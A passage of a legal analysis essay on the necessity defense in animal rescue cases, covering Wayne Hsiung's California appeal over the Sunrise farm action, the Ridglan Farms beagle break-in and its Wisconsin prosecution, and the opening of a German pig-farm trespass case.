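| 2 | Refusing to leave private property (misdemeanor) | Guilty | Upheld |
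| 3 | Conspiracy to trespass with intent to interfere with a business (felony) | No verdict | Not at issue |
| 4 | Trespass with intent to interfere with a business (misdemeanor) | Guilty | Reversed |

Hsiung made an offer of proof on every element of necessity. He said he had asked the authorities for help dozens of times, including on the morning of the Sunrise action, and that the activists had trained in nonviolence. Judge Laura Passaglia did not allow the defense and excluded all evidence about it. The jury could hear only the parts of the two legal opinions that did not concern necessity, and she acknowledged that the "vast majority" of them did.

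Hsiung's remaining defense relied on section 597e of the Penal Code, which lets people enter private property to feed and water an impounded animal that has gone without food and water for more than twelve hours. Passaglia allowed him to argue that he had honestly believed this section covered the activists. Such a belief would be a mistake of law, which can defeat a charge that requires specific intent.

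This restriction made Hsiung look insincere. The prosecutor had a Sunrise owner testify that he never saw activists give the hens food or water. The prosecutor then suggested to Aviram that the section does not cover large groups who come to film. Jurors who thought Hsiung's legal theory was about feeding hens would wonder why the activists had carried hens away. They did not know that most of the advice he received was about removing hens.

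Jurors deliberated from October 24 to November 2 and repeatedly asked about the mistake of law. They first asked whether the mistake had to be about the trespass law or about the law that Hsiung thought made his act legal, and Passaglia referred them to their instructions. Some days later they pointed out that she had told them not to use section 597e as a defense, and asked whether they could still treat it as the mistake of law. She said yes. The same day they asked whether "the law" in the instruction meant the trespass statute or the law in general. This was very close to the argument she had excluded, and she answered that they could consider a mistake about section 597e.

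Shortly before the verdict, the jurors asked whose mistake mattered for conspiracy. Passaglia replied that they could not convict Hsiung if every alleged co-conspirator lacked the required intent because of a mistake of law. The jurors then convicted him on three counts and deadlocked on count 3, which prosecutors dropped. The jurors' questions make it hard to argue that the excluded evidence was unimportant, though they don't show how the jurors would have voted if they had heard it.

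While in jail awaiting sentencing, Hsiung wrote that he apologized for nothing. Duane Morris' *Sonoma County Jury Convicts Animal Rights Leader In Farm Trespass Case* commented that his lack of remorse might well influence the sentence. Passaglia gave him 90 days in jail and two years of probation. Under the probation conditions listed in the Sonoma County District Attorney's Office's *Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Trespass and Trespass at Sonoma County Farms* (2023), he could not contact any alleged co-conspirator, go within 50 yards of the two farms, or enter any commercial animal feeding operation in the county without the owner's permission. He served about half of the jail term, according to Roemer.

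### Whether cruelty to an animal can count

Passaglia refused the necessity defense mainly because he held that it applies only to acts that protect people, as Judge Paul Lo had also held in Merced. The appeals court did not rely on that reason. Necessity rests on public policy, which the legislature sets, and the court agreed with Hsiung that California's cruelty statute makes cruelty to animals contrary to public policy. But it said this does not entitle people to intervene themselves on someone else's property, especially on a commercial farm that the state regulates under a separate code.

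The court's example from that code does not fit the case very well. It was a rule against removing livestock from slaughterhouse pens without a permit, but the Sunrise hens were in an egg farm's barns.

The judges then assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone who broke the law to prevent animal cruelty could plead necessity "in an appropriate case," but held that this was not one. In a footnote, they acknowledged that neither they nor the California Supreme Court had ever limited the defense to preventing physical harm to humans. They said the debate "raises interesting issues" but declined to address them.

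Some news reports have misstated this ruling. The appeals court held that Passaglia was right to refuse the necessity defense, and that the evidence blocked at trial mattered only to mistake of law. Hoodline (2026) reported instead that the trial judge had wrongly blocked evidence that could have supported a necessity defense. Local News Matters repeated DxE's claim that the court had rejected the argument that necessity categorically excludes animals, and Justin Marceau, Hsiung's lawyer on appeal, told the outlet the same thing.

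Marceau's claim is partly right. The court could have endorsed Passaglia's rule and chose not to, so California rescuers can still argue that animals count under the necessity defense. But the court only assumed this point for the sake of argument and did not decide it. *The People V. Wayne Hsiung* (2026), a short notice from the California Farm Bureau, which represents farmers, describes the result correctly.

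People who were not parties to the case had filed seven amicus briefs, all supporting Hsiung. Twenty-four law professors, including Laurence Tribe and Martha Nussbaum, signed a brief by Matthew Liebman. They argued that California courts had never decided whether a person may plead necessity for rescuing an animal from suffering. They called that suffering "a significant evil, both morally and legally," and therefore the kind of harm the defense is meant to prevent.

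Kristen Stilt pointed to three California laws: the hot-car law, a Good Samaritan law and the section on feeding impounded animals. She argued that together they express a public policy of letting people act to save animals from serious harm. A prosecutor could reply, as with the hot-car law alone, that the legislature has written no such law for farms.

In the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Application for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025), Christopher Berry argues that because judges created the necessity defense, they have a duty to keep it in line with current values and need not wait for the legislature. They did this in *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), which allowed the defense for a prisoner who escaped to avoid a sexual attack, after earlier decisions had refused it to prisoners in danger. Cruelty to animals is now a crime in California and can be a felony, and the state lets police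 enter a home without a warrant to help a live animal in distress.

Berry also noted that the necessity defense already covers threats to property. Under the common law, a person could destroy a dike to save more valuable property from a flood. In 2022 an Alaska appeals court held that damage to a boat and the loss of a salmon catch could be a "significant evil." It would be strange if someone could break the law to keep salmon fit for sale, but not to save a hen from dying of thirst.

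The state relied on the words "someone else" in California's standard jury instruction. Berry replied that jury instructions only restate the law, and that no California court had decided whether the law covers animals. The state also cited a 2013 Florida decision against a drunk driver who was taking a dying cat to an all-night clinic. Berry objected that the Florida judges had not explained why they held that "others" excludes animals.

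The property argument seems the most persuasive of these, because a judge can accept it without taking a view on the moral status of hens. Its weakness, which also appeared in the Hawaii dolphin case, is that people who save property normally save it for its owner, whereas a farm rescuer takes the animal from its owner.

Berry's brief was almost entirely about whether cruelty is a significant evil. But Passaglia had given a second reason for refusing the defense, that a planned action is not a response to immediate danger, and the appeals court based its decision on that reason.

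### Why planning defeated the defense

California courts require the harm to be imminent. The appeals judges noted that the activists had prepared well in advance. They had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian to assess the footage, and organized and trained groups for vigils, a lockdown and rescues in biohazard suits. Both actions also took place during or just before the annual conference. The judges quoted Hsiung's own statement that "these were not hasty decisions" and concluded that no reasonable jury could find that he had acted in an emergency.

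The conference dates are the best evidence for this conclusion. A hen that could not reach water when Aviram signed her opinion on May 17 would almost certainly have been dead by May 29, the last day of the conference, and somebody trying to save the hen would not have waited until then.

Much of what happened at the farms, such as locking people to machinery and holding a vigil, was also unnecessary for getting a sick hen to a vet. Even if a jury could excuse a small team for carrying out dying birds, it would be harder to excuse a demonstration by hundreds of people.

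The other preparations are weaker evidence against an emergency, because the necessity defense practically requires them. A defendant's belief must be reasonable, which is why Hsiung consulted a veterinarian. His actions must not create a greater danger, which is why the activists wore protective suits and trained in nonviolence. If the same steps also disprove an emergency, rescuers lose the defense whether or not they prepared.

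Suppose a woman who worries about dogs in hot cars spends May buying a window hammer, reading the law and taking a course in animal first aid. In August she finds a dog collapsing in a parked car. She has been prepared for months, but the dog's emergency began perhaps twenty minutes ago. Her preparation would count against her only if she had known all along about this dog in this car and waited.

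Hsiung's case falls between these two situations. He knew which farm he meant to enter and he waited, but he could not have known which hens would be dying when he arrived. A farm's conditions can be permanent while the danger to each bird is immediate. If, to use an invented rate, one hen in 10,000 was within a day of death, a flock of 800,000 would contain 80 such hens on any given day, and a different 80 the next.

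Berry made a similar reply after the ruling, telling the Daily Journal that "cruelty does not stop being an emergency simply because it is ongoing." He would define an emergency as cruelty that continues after a rescuer has exhausted the lawful remedies and the police have declined to step in. The problem with this definition is that it merges two elements of the defense, because a harm would become an emergency whenever the rescuer had run out of lawful alternatives. It would also make the emergency at a large farm more or less permanent and let people enter on any day they chose, which judges have good reason to resist.

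The court's definition of an emergency seems too narrow, though. It quoted a dictionary that defines an emergency as arising from "an unforeseen combination of circumstances," and a California health statute that defines it as a need for immediate medical attention. It then held that the activists were not responding to "an unforeseen situation presenting a need for immediate medical attention." This combines the two definitions into a test stricter than either one, which would exclude a hen bleeding under a cage if someone had foreseen the injury, even though she needs immediate attention.

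One of the court's own precedents is also hard to reconcile with the word "unforeseen." The homeless man who won a necessity instruction in 1998 could expect the same harm every night, and the judges cited his case without explaining the difference. They noted in a footnote that some versions of the defense do not require imminence separately, but treat the immediacy of the danger as one factor in whether the defendant's belief was reasonable. Under such a version, Hsiung's delay would have been for the jury to weigh.

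Hsiung also cited a 2021 decision in which the Washington Supreme Court allowed a climate protester to argue necessity. The California court disagreed with that decision to the extent that it conflicted with California precedent.

### The sworn complaint nobody filed

The court was also concerned that Hsiung had not tried every lawful remedy. Under section 599a of the Penal Code, a person can swear to a magistrate that they believe animal cruelty is happening, or is about to happen, at a particular place. The magistrate must then "issue and deliver immediately" a warrant for an officer to search the place and arrest anyone violating the cruelty laws. Hsiung had reported the farms to the authorities many times, but there was no evidence that he had ever filed a sworn complaint.

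This is a reasonable criticism, especially of a lawyer. A sworn complaint goes to a judge, so a person can file one even after the district attorney and sheriff have declined to act. A defendant who has not done so can hardly claim to have exhausted the alternatives.

It is less certain that the procedure would have worked. As the court quoted it, the statute authorizes but does not require an officer to search, and the officer might work for the same sheriff who had ignored the earlier complaints. The US Constitution also requires probable cause for a search warrant, so a magistrate presumably could not issue one based only on a sincere belief.

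In *Lovercamp*, the court accepted that a prisoner need not complain again if there is "a history of futile complaints." The judges in Hsiung's case quoted that condition but did not discuss whether dozens of ignored reports met it. His defense would still have failed under *Lovercamp*, which also requires a specific threat "in the immediate future." But *Lovercamp* treats the history of complaints and the immediacy of the threat as separate questions, so a prisoner who has complained for months may still face an immediate threat.

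The judges said only that they "question" Hsiung's claim that he had no legal alternative. They based their formal conclusion on the lack of an emergency, so their remarks about section 599a are more of a warning than a second holding. Rescuers can fairly easily respond to the warning by swearing out a complaint before they enter a farm. Because the statute calls for an immediate warrant, they could in principle file in the morning and know by evening whether anyone would act. That would reduce the conflict between trying lawful remedies and acting in time. But if officers searched the farm and found nothing illegal, the rescuers would have trouble claiming that their belief was reasonable.

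### Why two convictions were still reversed

Passaglia had reasoned that a belief in necessity cannot support a mistake-of-law defense, because necessity does not negate any element of a crime. The appeals court agreed that necessity does not negate an element but held that Passaglia had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. The court focused instead on how a sincere belief in necessity had affected Hsiung's intent.

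On the conspiracy charge, the court relied on the 2005 marijuana case, under which a conspirator must intend to break the law. If Hsiung trusted the advice of a law professor and a former prosecutor that necessity would justify going in, he believed he was acting lawfully and so lacked that intent, even though the advice was wrong.

The state argued that the two defenses are incompatible, because a person cannot believe both that his conduct was lawful and that he had no choice but to break the law. The court called this logic "flawed." Someone who kills an attacker in self-defense knows that killing is normally a crime but believes that this killing was legal. Likewise, Hsiung could have known that trespassing is a crime but believed that the law excused this trespass.

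The reasoning is less convincing for count 4, trespass with intent to interfere with a business. That statute requires a purpose of obstructing or injuring the business, but not an intent to break the law. A person who sincerely believes the law permits stopping a processing line can still intend to stop it. The court treated this offense and conspiracy alike because both require specific intent, but its main precedents were about conspiracy.

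Count 2 required no specific intent, so the conviction for refusing to leave stands. A jury that believed Hsiung would have to acquit him of conspiring to refuse to leave, but could still convict him of refusing to leave. Simpson (2026), in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, notes that refusing to leave is easier to prove and still carries up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

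The state did not try to show that any error was harmless. The judges held that the error was not harmless beyond a reasonable doubt, because the jury had heard "a much more limited version of the story." They did not decide whether Hsiung's belief was sincere or whether a judge could exclude the legal and veterinary opinions on other grounds.

Aviram's wording might have caused Hsiung difficulty at a retrial. She wrote that a rescuer should be able to argue necessity successfully, which is a prediction about a trial. A prosecutor could say that a man who expects to win in court knows he is taking a legal risk, and that this differs from believing his conduct is lawful.

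The court rejected Hsiung's other arguments in a part of the opinion that it did not certify as precedent. He argued that the aiding-and-abetting law punished him for speech in support of other activists, since the jury instruction included the word "promote." The court answered that the law punishes only people who know of a crime and intend to further it. He also argued that the trespass statute favored labor unions by exempting their lawful activities, but the statute also exempts activities that the state or federal constitution protects.

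### A moral code as a defense

The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the state supreme court to depublish the opinion, which would have prevented lawyers from citing it as precedent. Seth Schalit, who wrote the request for Bonta's office, complained that the opinion "makes a defendant's own moral code a defense to specific intent crimes." He wrote that "a belief in necessity is now a defense," so someone could interfere with a business, know that the law forbids it, and escape conviction because he thought he was serving the greater good.

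Schalit's summary is fairly accurate for crimes of specific intent, but the complaint about a moral code goes too far, because the court required a belief about the law. The ruling does not help an activist who believes a rescue is illegal but morally required.

In practice the line is hard to apply, because the necessity defense requires people to compare evils. An activist who is certain that an animal's suffering outweighs a farmer's property rights will easily persuade himself that this is also the legal position. The objection is strongest for count 4, where the state has to prove that the defendant had a purpose of interfering with the business, which he may openly admit.

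The good-faith requirement still limits the defense, and jurors can disbelieve the defendant. Simpson, who writes for agricultural landowners, expects that a "result-oriented legal opinion by an animal rights lawyer" will tend to undermine a good-faith claim. The warning is fair for lawyers who share the activists' cause, though a criminal law professor and a former federal prosecutor are more credible than most.

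A mistake-of-law instruction also guarantees nothing, since Zoe Rosenberg's jury received one in 2025 and still convicted her.

Hsiung's appeal has probably made this defense harder for future rescuers to use. In 2018 no California appeals court had ruled on necessity in an open rescue, so a lawyer could honestly advise that the defense should work. Now a published opinion holds that months of planning contradict a claim of emergency, and activists who read it will struggle to say they believed otherwise. They would need advice explaining why their case is different, for example because a magistrate had rejected a sworn complaint that morning.

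### The California Supreme Court and the dismissal

Both sides asked the California Supreme Court to review the case (S297000). Hsiung's supporters wanted a ruling that animal cruelty is an evil the necessity defense covers and that ongoing cruelty can be an emergency. The state wanted the court to correct the ruling on mistake of law. The Supreme Court of California's *Results from the petition conference of 7/29/2026* (2026) records the outcome as "Denied (review & depublish)," with no justice publicly noting a dissent.

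The opinion remains published after the denial, so trial judges throughout California must follow it unless another appeals court disagrees. It does not bind courts in other states, including the Wisconsin court due to try activists over the Ridglan Farms beagles in January 2027. The denial does not mean that the justices agreed with the opinion.

The appeals court had sent counts 1 and 4 back for a possible retrial. On August 28, 2026, Hsiung's lawyers announced in the Animal Activist Legal Defense Project's *State Dismisses Charges Against Animal Rights Activist After Appellate Court Reversal* (2026) that there would be no retrial. It is not clear on what terms the state dismissed the charges, or whether prosecutors gave up the right to refile them.

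It is also unclear what will happen to the restitution Hsiung owes. In November 2025, before the reversal, Passaglia ordered him to pay $191,704. The Sonoma County District Attorney's Office's *DxE Co-founder Ordered to Pay $191,704 In Restitution* (2025) attributes the order to both trespass and the felony conspiracy conviction, which no longer stands. Hsiung still has one misdemeanor conviction, for refusing to leave private property. Unless prosecutors refile, no jury will decide whether he honestly believed that the law allowed him to be there.

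## The Ridglan Farms beagles in Wisconsin

On March 15, 2026, while his California appeal was pending, Wayne Hsiung led dozens of activists into Ridglan Farms, a breeder of research dogs about 30 miles outside Madison, Wisconsin. They left with 22 beagles. By then a judge had found probable cause that Ridglan had committed crimes against its dogs, and a special prosecutor had concluded that he could charge the company with a felony. According to Wisconsin Law Journal's *Judge advances case in Ridglan Farms break-in* (2026), Hsiung told supporters that there had probably never been an open rescue with this much evidence of abuse. But in November the trial judge ruled that Hsiung could not use such evidence to argue that the rescue was justified.

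### From three beagles to a special prosecutor

Ridglan had bred beagles for laboratories since the 1960s and was the country's second-largest breeder of its kind. In 2017 Hsiung and two others took three beagles from cages there. Prosecutors charged them with burglary and theft, but the case was dismissed on the first day of trial, in March 2024. In Simple Heart's *Why We Have the Right to Rescue the Ridglan Dogs*, Hsiung regrets that the dismissal left the argument for a right to rescue undeveloped in court.

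The activists then turned to an unusual Wisconsin statute that lets citizens ask a judge to issue a criminal complaint when a district attorney refuses to charge someone. A local group, Dane4Dogs, petitioned the court in 2024, and former Ridglan employees testified about the conditions. In January 2025 Judge Rhonda Lanford found probable cause for "multiple criminal violations," as quoted in UnchainedTV's *Justice for Beagles as Judge Approves Special Prosecutor* (2025). On February 5 she appointed Tim Gruenke, the district attorney of La Crosse County, as special prosecutor.

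Probable cause is a low standard. Gruenke had to ask whether he could convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, and for most of the allegations he decided he could not. Gruenke (2025), in *Report of Special Prosecutor*, explains why he rejected four of the five groups of possible charges:

- *Devocalization*, surgery to quiet a dog's bark. The only eyewitness had left the company in 2010, and the time limit for a felony charge is six years.
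- *Shelter and space.* Inspectors confirmed that the cages were large enough to comply with the rules, and Ridglan had corrected earlier deficiencies.
- *Sanitation and ventilation.* The findings conflicted, and state investigators offered no opinion that the problems were chronic enough to be criminal.
- *Injuries from the cages.* The evidence concerned a handful of dogs, and Gruenke thought dangerous cages would have hurt many more.

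The fifth group was about "cherry eye," a condition in which a gland in a dog's eyelid swells or slips out of place. The company's own records proved that Ridglan routinely let employees who were not veterinarians cut out part of the gland without general anesthesia. The state veterinary board and agriculture department had found that the procedure fell below current standards of care. Gruenke concluded that this was criminal mistreatment he could charge as a felony.

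Gruenke still saw several ways to lose. Another Dane County judge, Stephen Ehlke, had ruled in a different case that the statute did not let him appoint a special prosecutor, so an appeals court might overturn a conviction. Wisconsin's cruelty law also exempts approved research at federally regulated facilities. Gruenke thought he could defeat a defense based on that exemption, because the dogs Ridglan bred for sale were not part of its own research, but a judge might disagree. Jurors from farming backgrounds might also see nothing unusual in the procedure.

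Even a conviction would not have let Gruenke close the farm or seize the dogs, so on October 28, 2025, he agreed not to prosecute if Ridglan surrendered its state breeding license by July 1, 2026. The company admitted no fault. It could keep selling dogs to laboratories until the deadline and could still breed dogs for its own research afterward. In FOX6 News' *Wisconsin dog breeder to give up license to avoid criminal charges*, Gruenke said that closing the breeding business was "more than I can get out of a criminal prosecution."

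### The break-in and the release

The agreement placed no requirements on Ridglan about the dogs it still held, so the Nonhuman Rights Project asked a court for a writ of habeas corpus on behalf of about 2,000 beagles. The writ is the traditional remedy for a person held unlawfully. Ehlke, who heard the case, said he was sympathetic and that people in 50 or 100 years might wonder what the courts had been thinking. The Dane County Circuit Court dismissed the petition on February 6 in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2026).

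Five weeks later the activists arrived at about 8:30 on a Sunday morning. The Dane County Sheriff's Office put their number at 50 to 60. The activists cut through the fence, punched through a window and carried out beagles while one security guard was on duty. Jerry Blizzard, the town constable and the owner's son-in-law, slashed the tires of a van full of dogs and rammed it with his truck. Police arrested about 27 people. Some reports put the number of dogs taken at 23, but the charges concern 22.

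Hundreds of activists came back on Saturday, April 18, hoping to take all the remaining dogs. *Activists charged, farm cited, after Ridglan beagle raid* (Holmes, 2026) reports that Ridglan had fortified its perimeter and had filled a trench with manure without a permit, for which it was cited. Police used tear gas, pepper spray and rubber bullets and arrested about 25 people, and no dogs left the site. Activists sued Ridglan and the sheriff's department over the force used. Ridglan called the claims meritless, and Sheriff Kalvin Barrett told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that officers were "just trying to protect the property and uphold the law."

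On April 29 Ridglan announced that it would sell most of its dogs to two animal welfare groups, Big Dog Ranch Rescue and the Center for a Humane Economy. The deal covered 1,500 beagles at an undisclosed price and excluded about 500. The first dogs left on May 1. In mid-June Ridglan agreed to stop its own testing and hand over the rest, according to the Investigative Journalism Bureau's *Controversial breeder Ridglan donates remaining dogs to rescue, reportedly to close doors*. Ridglan gave up its license on July 1 as promised. The last dogs left on August 12, bringing the total since May 1 to more than 2,100, according to Polcyn (2026) in *Ridglan Farms beagles*.

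### Fifty-one defendants

Prosecutors have charged 51 people over the March break-in. They charged the alleged leaders in April and the rest on July 3, two days after Ridglan surrendered its license.

| | The four alleged leaders | The other 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Wayne Hsiung, Aditya Aswani, Misha Lunsky, Dean Wyrzykowski | Others accused of taking part or helping |
| Charges | Burglary, criminal damage to property, theft and attempted theft; prosecutors later moved to drop some counts, but not burglary | Burglary as a party to a crime |
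| Longest possible sentence | 31 years on the original four counts | Twelve and a half years |
| Stage reached | Trial in January 2027 | First appearance on October 19, 2026 |

A person can be guilty as a party to a crime by helping others commit it, so any of the 47 could be guilty without having touched a dog. One of them, Amy Van Aartsen, co-founded the Marty Project, which opposes research on dogs. She told FOX6 News that she stayed on public property throughout the break-in and had come to give moral support. She believes prosecutors charged her because she later arranged for the station to meet one of the dogs at her home. Another of the 47 is Alexandra Paul, the actress whom a California jury acquitted in 2023 of stealing a chicken.

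The evidence for the April charges at the preliminary hearing on April 29 was video of the March break-in. Some early reports had linked the charges to the failed second attempt in April, because prosecutors filed them three days after it. The sheriff has separately recommended charges over that attempt. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Animal rights activists set for trial in beagle raid case* (2026) reported that the trial of the four would start in late September, but it has since moved to January.

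### The justification defense in Wisconsin

On September 28, 2026, defense lawyers announced in the Animal Activist Legal Defense Project's *Dog Rescuers Lay Out Legal Defense* (2026) that their clients would argue the rescue was legally justified. They asked Judge John Hyland to admit evidence of cruelty at Ridglan to show that the four were rescuing dogs rather than committing burglary. The Madison Focal's *Dane County judge blocks 'rescue defense' in Ridglan Farms break-in trial* (2026) reported on November 20 that Hyland had refused the request. Chris Carraway, who represents Aswani, responded that "the jury will get only part of the story."

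The Madison Focal's account of the ruling doesn't include Hyland's reasons, the prosecution's arguments, or the statute behind the motion, but Wisconsin law suggests what the difficulties were. The state recognizes several "privileges" that excuse otherwise criminal conduct, and the relevant ones are necessity, coercion and defense of others. In his newsletter, Hsiung explains how each might apply to Ridglan, but acknowledges that judges may reject many of these theories.

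The necessity defense is much narrower in Wisconsin than in California. Under Wisconsin Statutes' *939.47 Necessity* (2025), the defendant must have acted under "pressure of natural physical forces." Those forces must have made him reasonably believe his act was the only way to prevent an imminent public disaster, or imminent death or great bodily harm to himself or another. Hsiung accepts that this rules out harm caused by people, such as the eye surgeries, but he argues that infection and psychological breakdown are natural forces even in a caged dog.

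This argument has some merit. Heat endangers a dog in a hot car even if a person left it there, and it would be odd for the statute to exclude such a case for that reason. But Wisconsin courts have read the phrase "natural physical forces" strictly. The annotations in Wisconsin Statutes' *939.47 Necessity* (2015) include a ruling that heroin addiction does not qualify, which weakens an argument based on the biology of stress. Hsiung could answer that addicts usually chose to take the drug, whereas the dogs did not choose their situation. In a 1980 case, a Wisconsin appeals court also refused the defense to a demonstrator who tried to stop a shipment of nuclear fuel because he thought it unsafe.

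The statute's other conditions are no easier to meet. Activists had said publicly before the break-in that they might carry out a mass rescue, so a judge could decide, as the California appeals court did in April, that a planned action is not a response to an emergency. The defense would also have to persuade Hyland that the word "another" in the statute can refer to a dog.

Coercion usually excuses someone who commits a crime because another person has threatened him. Hsiung argues that Ridglan's threat to go on abusing dogs effectively coerced the rescuers. In a 2004 case cited in the Wisconsin Legislature's annotations, an appeals court limited the defense to people who believed that committing a crime was their only way to escape immediate death or great bodily harm. The defendant feared that a companion would hurt him if he disobeyed, but the court held that obeying was his safest option,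 not his only one. Activists who could have gone home have a weaker claim to the defense than he did.

Defense of others, which allows force to protect a "third person" from unlawful interference, looks more promising at first because it does not require a threat of death or serious injury. Kristen Stilt wrote a brief for the earlier Ridglan case about Wisconsin decisions that let police enter homes without a warrant to help abused animals. Hsiung infers from them that the law already treats animals as persons for this purpose. That inference seems too quick, since a court can decide that a suffering dog justifies entering a house without considering the dog a person. The decisions are stronger evidence that animal suffering can be an emergency.

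Hsiung also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a privilege. Wisconsin lets authorities treat an abused animal as unclaimed, and private parties can take custody of an abandoned animal "on behalf of a political subdivision" if they bring it to a pound. He thinks volunteers enforcing the cruelty law act on the county's behalf. The county, whose deputies arrested the volunteers, would presumably disagree. But burglary and theft both depend on intent, so a sincere belief that Ridglan had lost its rights to the dogs could matter even if it was wrong.

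The January trial may depend on how much of this last argument the defendants can still make. Hyland has ruled out cruelty as a justification, but the prosecution still has to prove what the defendants intended. They would struggle to explain why they thought Ridglan had forfeited its dogs without mentioning what they believed it had done to the animals. If Hyland excludes that evidence too, the defendants would have a serious argument on appeal.

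### Whether the official finding helps the rescuers

Most open rescuers have to persuade a judge that the treatment they saw was illegal, but at Ridglan a judge and a prosecutor had already said that some of it was. Their statements greatly strengthen the claim that the activists' belief was reasonable. They also weaken the usual objection that the activists were asking a jury to overrule the legislature, because the legislature had made the mistreatment a crime.

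The same finding makes it harder to show that the activists had no lawful alternative. The citizens' petition had worked, and by March 15 breeding for sale was three and a half months from ending. A prosecutor could fairly argue that the activists broke in after winning. Wisconsin's necessity statute requires the crime to be the "only means" of preventing the harm, and more than 2,100 dogs left the farm lawfully within five months of the break-in.

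The defense can reply that the remedy did not cover these dogs. Gruenke's agreement let Ridglan sell them to laboratories until July, and the one lawsuit brought on their behalf had just failed. The activists also could not have been sure in March that a sale to rescue groups would happen, and courts judge necessity by what a defendant reasonably believed at the time. But Ehlke's order could be appealed, and the lawyers did not appeal until May 18, two months after the break-in. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2026) then asked for an order to stop Ridglan from killing healthy dogs while the appeal was pending. The activists could have made both requests before they cut the fence.

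A larger problem is that the 22 dogs may not have faced the harm that officials found criminal. The felony Gruenke identified was the eye surgery. He wrote that the dogs involved had probably been sold long before, and that Ridglan had used the substandard procedure "until recently." The 22 dogs still faced life in a cage and the prospect of a laboratory, but officials had not found either to be a crime. The campaign group Animal Wellness Action disputes this, saying later inspections confirmed that abuse continued despite orders to correct it. Such evidence would help the defense far more than Lanford's finding, especially if it covered the weeks before March 15.

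The 2017 rescue might have been a better test. The activists had much less official support for their belief that the treatment was illegal, but they could more plausibly say that nobody in authority would act. The case was dismissed in 2024, so no court had to rule on either point.

### What closed Ridglan

Van Aartsen told FOX6 News that she did not think the dogs would be free without the March break-in. Ridglan announced the sale six weeks after the break-in and eleven days after the failed attempt in April, which makes her claim look plausible. But the two rescue groups said the sale was being planned before the protests. Both sides have a motive to favor their own account. Activists facing prison want their actions to have mattered, and groups negotiating with a breeder would rather not seem to reward burglary.

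Gruenke's threat of a felony charge best explains why Ridglan lost its breeding license. The break-in cannot explain it, because the company had already agreed in October 2025 to give up the license. Gruenke could make the threat only because of the petition and Lanford's ruling, and he credits the veterinary board, which suspended the license of Ridglan's lead veterinarian that September, with strengthening his case. The state agriculture department also withdrew an exception that had let the company ship puppies less than seven weeks old, according to an email to supporters from the campaigner Wayne Pacelle. The county board voted 30–5 to urge the state to revoke the breeding license, but Gruenke writes that the resolution had little impact on his investigation.

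The 2017 rescue probably contributed indirectly. Hsiung describes the petition as a way of turning the tables after his own case ended, so without the rescue and the resulting prosecution, the petition might have come later or not at all. But the evidence for Gruenke's one viable charge came from the company's records and state officials, not from the rescuers' footage.

Weak demand may have contributed more to the sale than the break-in did. Gruenke had expected Ridglan to sell all its dogs by February or March, but it sold only about 140 in roughly the first three months after the agreement, according to records that activists gave to FOX6 News (*Animal rights group sues Ridglan Farms, seeking legal rights for beagles*). At that rate, it would have sold fewer than 400 of its more than 2,200 dogs by the July deadline. Ridglan had a strong reason to accept a rescue group's offer because it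 had to feed the remaining dogs and would have no license to sell them after June.

The reason for the weak demand is less clear. Dane4Dogs had written to Ridglan's customers, urging them to stop buying and warning that it would publish their names if they didn't. FOX6 News' *Wisconsin dog breeder sues activists, judge hears oral arguments* (2025) reported that Ridglan called this extortion and sued in April 2025. A judge dismissed the case. The lawsuit suggests that the company took the letter seriously, but laboratories might also have looked for other suppliers because Ridglan was about to lose its license.

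The 2026 actions most plausibly affected the last 500 dogs. The October agreement let Ridglan keep dogs for its own research, and these 500 remained after the April sale. In June the company gave them up and stopped all testing. The March break-in, the failed attempt in April and the cost of guarding against another could well have influenced that decision, but so could the pending appeal and the loss of most of its business. Ridglan has not publicly explained the choice. *A chapter closes as the remaining Ridglan beagles are freed* (Holmes, 2026) quotes a statement from the animal rights group PETA crediting years of pressure. The break-in itself freed 22 dogs, about one for every hundred that left by agreement.

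### Whether prosecution serves the campaign

Hsiung has called the case a "test for our legal system," and after the April hearing his lawyer said he did not want the judge to dismiss it. Hsiung, Justin Marceau and a co-author have called this strategy voluntary prosecution. Their defense organization, the Animal Activist Legal Defense Project, follows it too. Its *AALDP 2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes turning cases about activists into "public stories about animals," and says press coverage of Ridglan contributed to the farm's coming closure.

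Ridglan offers some support for the strategy, but the case against the company damaged it the most. The activists started that case after a prosecution of activists had ended without a verdict. At the hearing, former employees could testify about the dogs for as long as the judge found it useful. Hyland's ruling will keep much of the same evidence from the jury at the January trial, and the verdict can't help any of the dogs because they have all left.

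The prosecution still gives the activists a good argument about priorities. Carraway told Wisconsin Public Radio that none of this would have happened if the county had put a small part of the same effort into the cruelty complaints. Prosecutors also had not charged Blizzard three months after the sheriff referred him for reckless driving and criminal damage, though they had charged 51 activists. The Dane County Sheriff's Office has replied that its role is to enforce the criminal law, and its *Ridglan Farms Update* cites the exemption for research.

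Prosecutions can also scare activists away. Hsiung recalls in his newsletter, Simple Heart, that when Adam Durand faced jail in New York twenty years ago for rescuing hens, activists across the country stopped doing open rescues. He believes activists are now more willing to fight back after a loss, and the return of hundreds of people in April, a month after 27 arrests, supports this. But volunteers may be harder to find now that prosecutors have charged 51 people with felonies over the events of a single morning.

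An acquittal in January would bring publicity but leave Hyland's ruling unreviewed, because there would be no appeal. A conviction would let the four ask a Wisconsin appeals court whether an animal can be "another," which Hsiung has wanted a court to consider since 2024. He chose that risk and, as a lawyer, understood it, but some of the 47 may not have. Van Aartsen said she was ready to prove in court that the rescue was legal, but she called the possible sentence "a lot to sit with."

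## Necessity for animals in German, Canadian and British courts

In Germany, a necessity defense based on animal suffering has succeeded. Three activists entered a pig farm in Saxony-Anhalt at night, filmed breaches of animal welfare rules and left without taking any animals. The farm held 65,000 animals, according to Wild beim Wild, an animal advocacy site. Prosecutors charged the three with trespass. A district court acquitted them in 2016, and the Magdeburg Regional Court upheld the acquittals in October 2017. The prosecutors appealed again, and on February 22, 2018, the higher regional court in Naumburg, the highest court to hear the case, rejected that appeal too (2 Rv 157/17). It did not need to decide whether an animal can be "another."

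### Section 34 step by step

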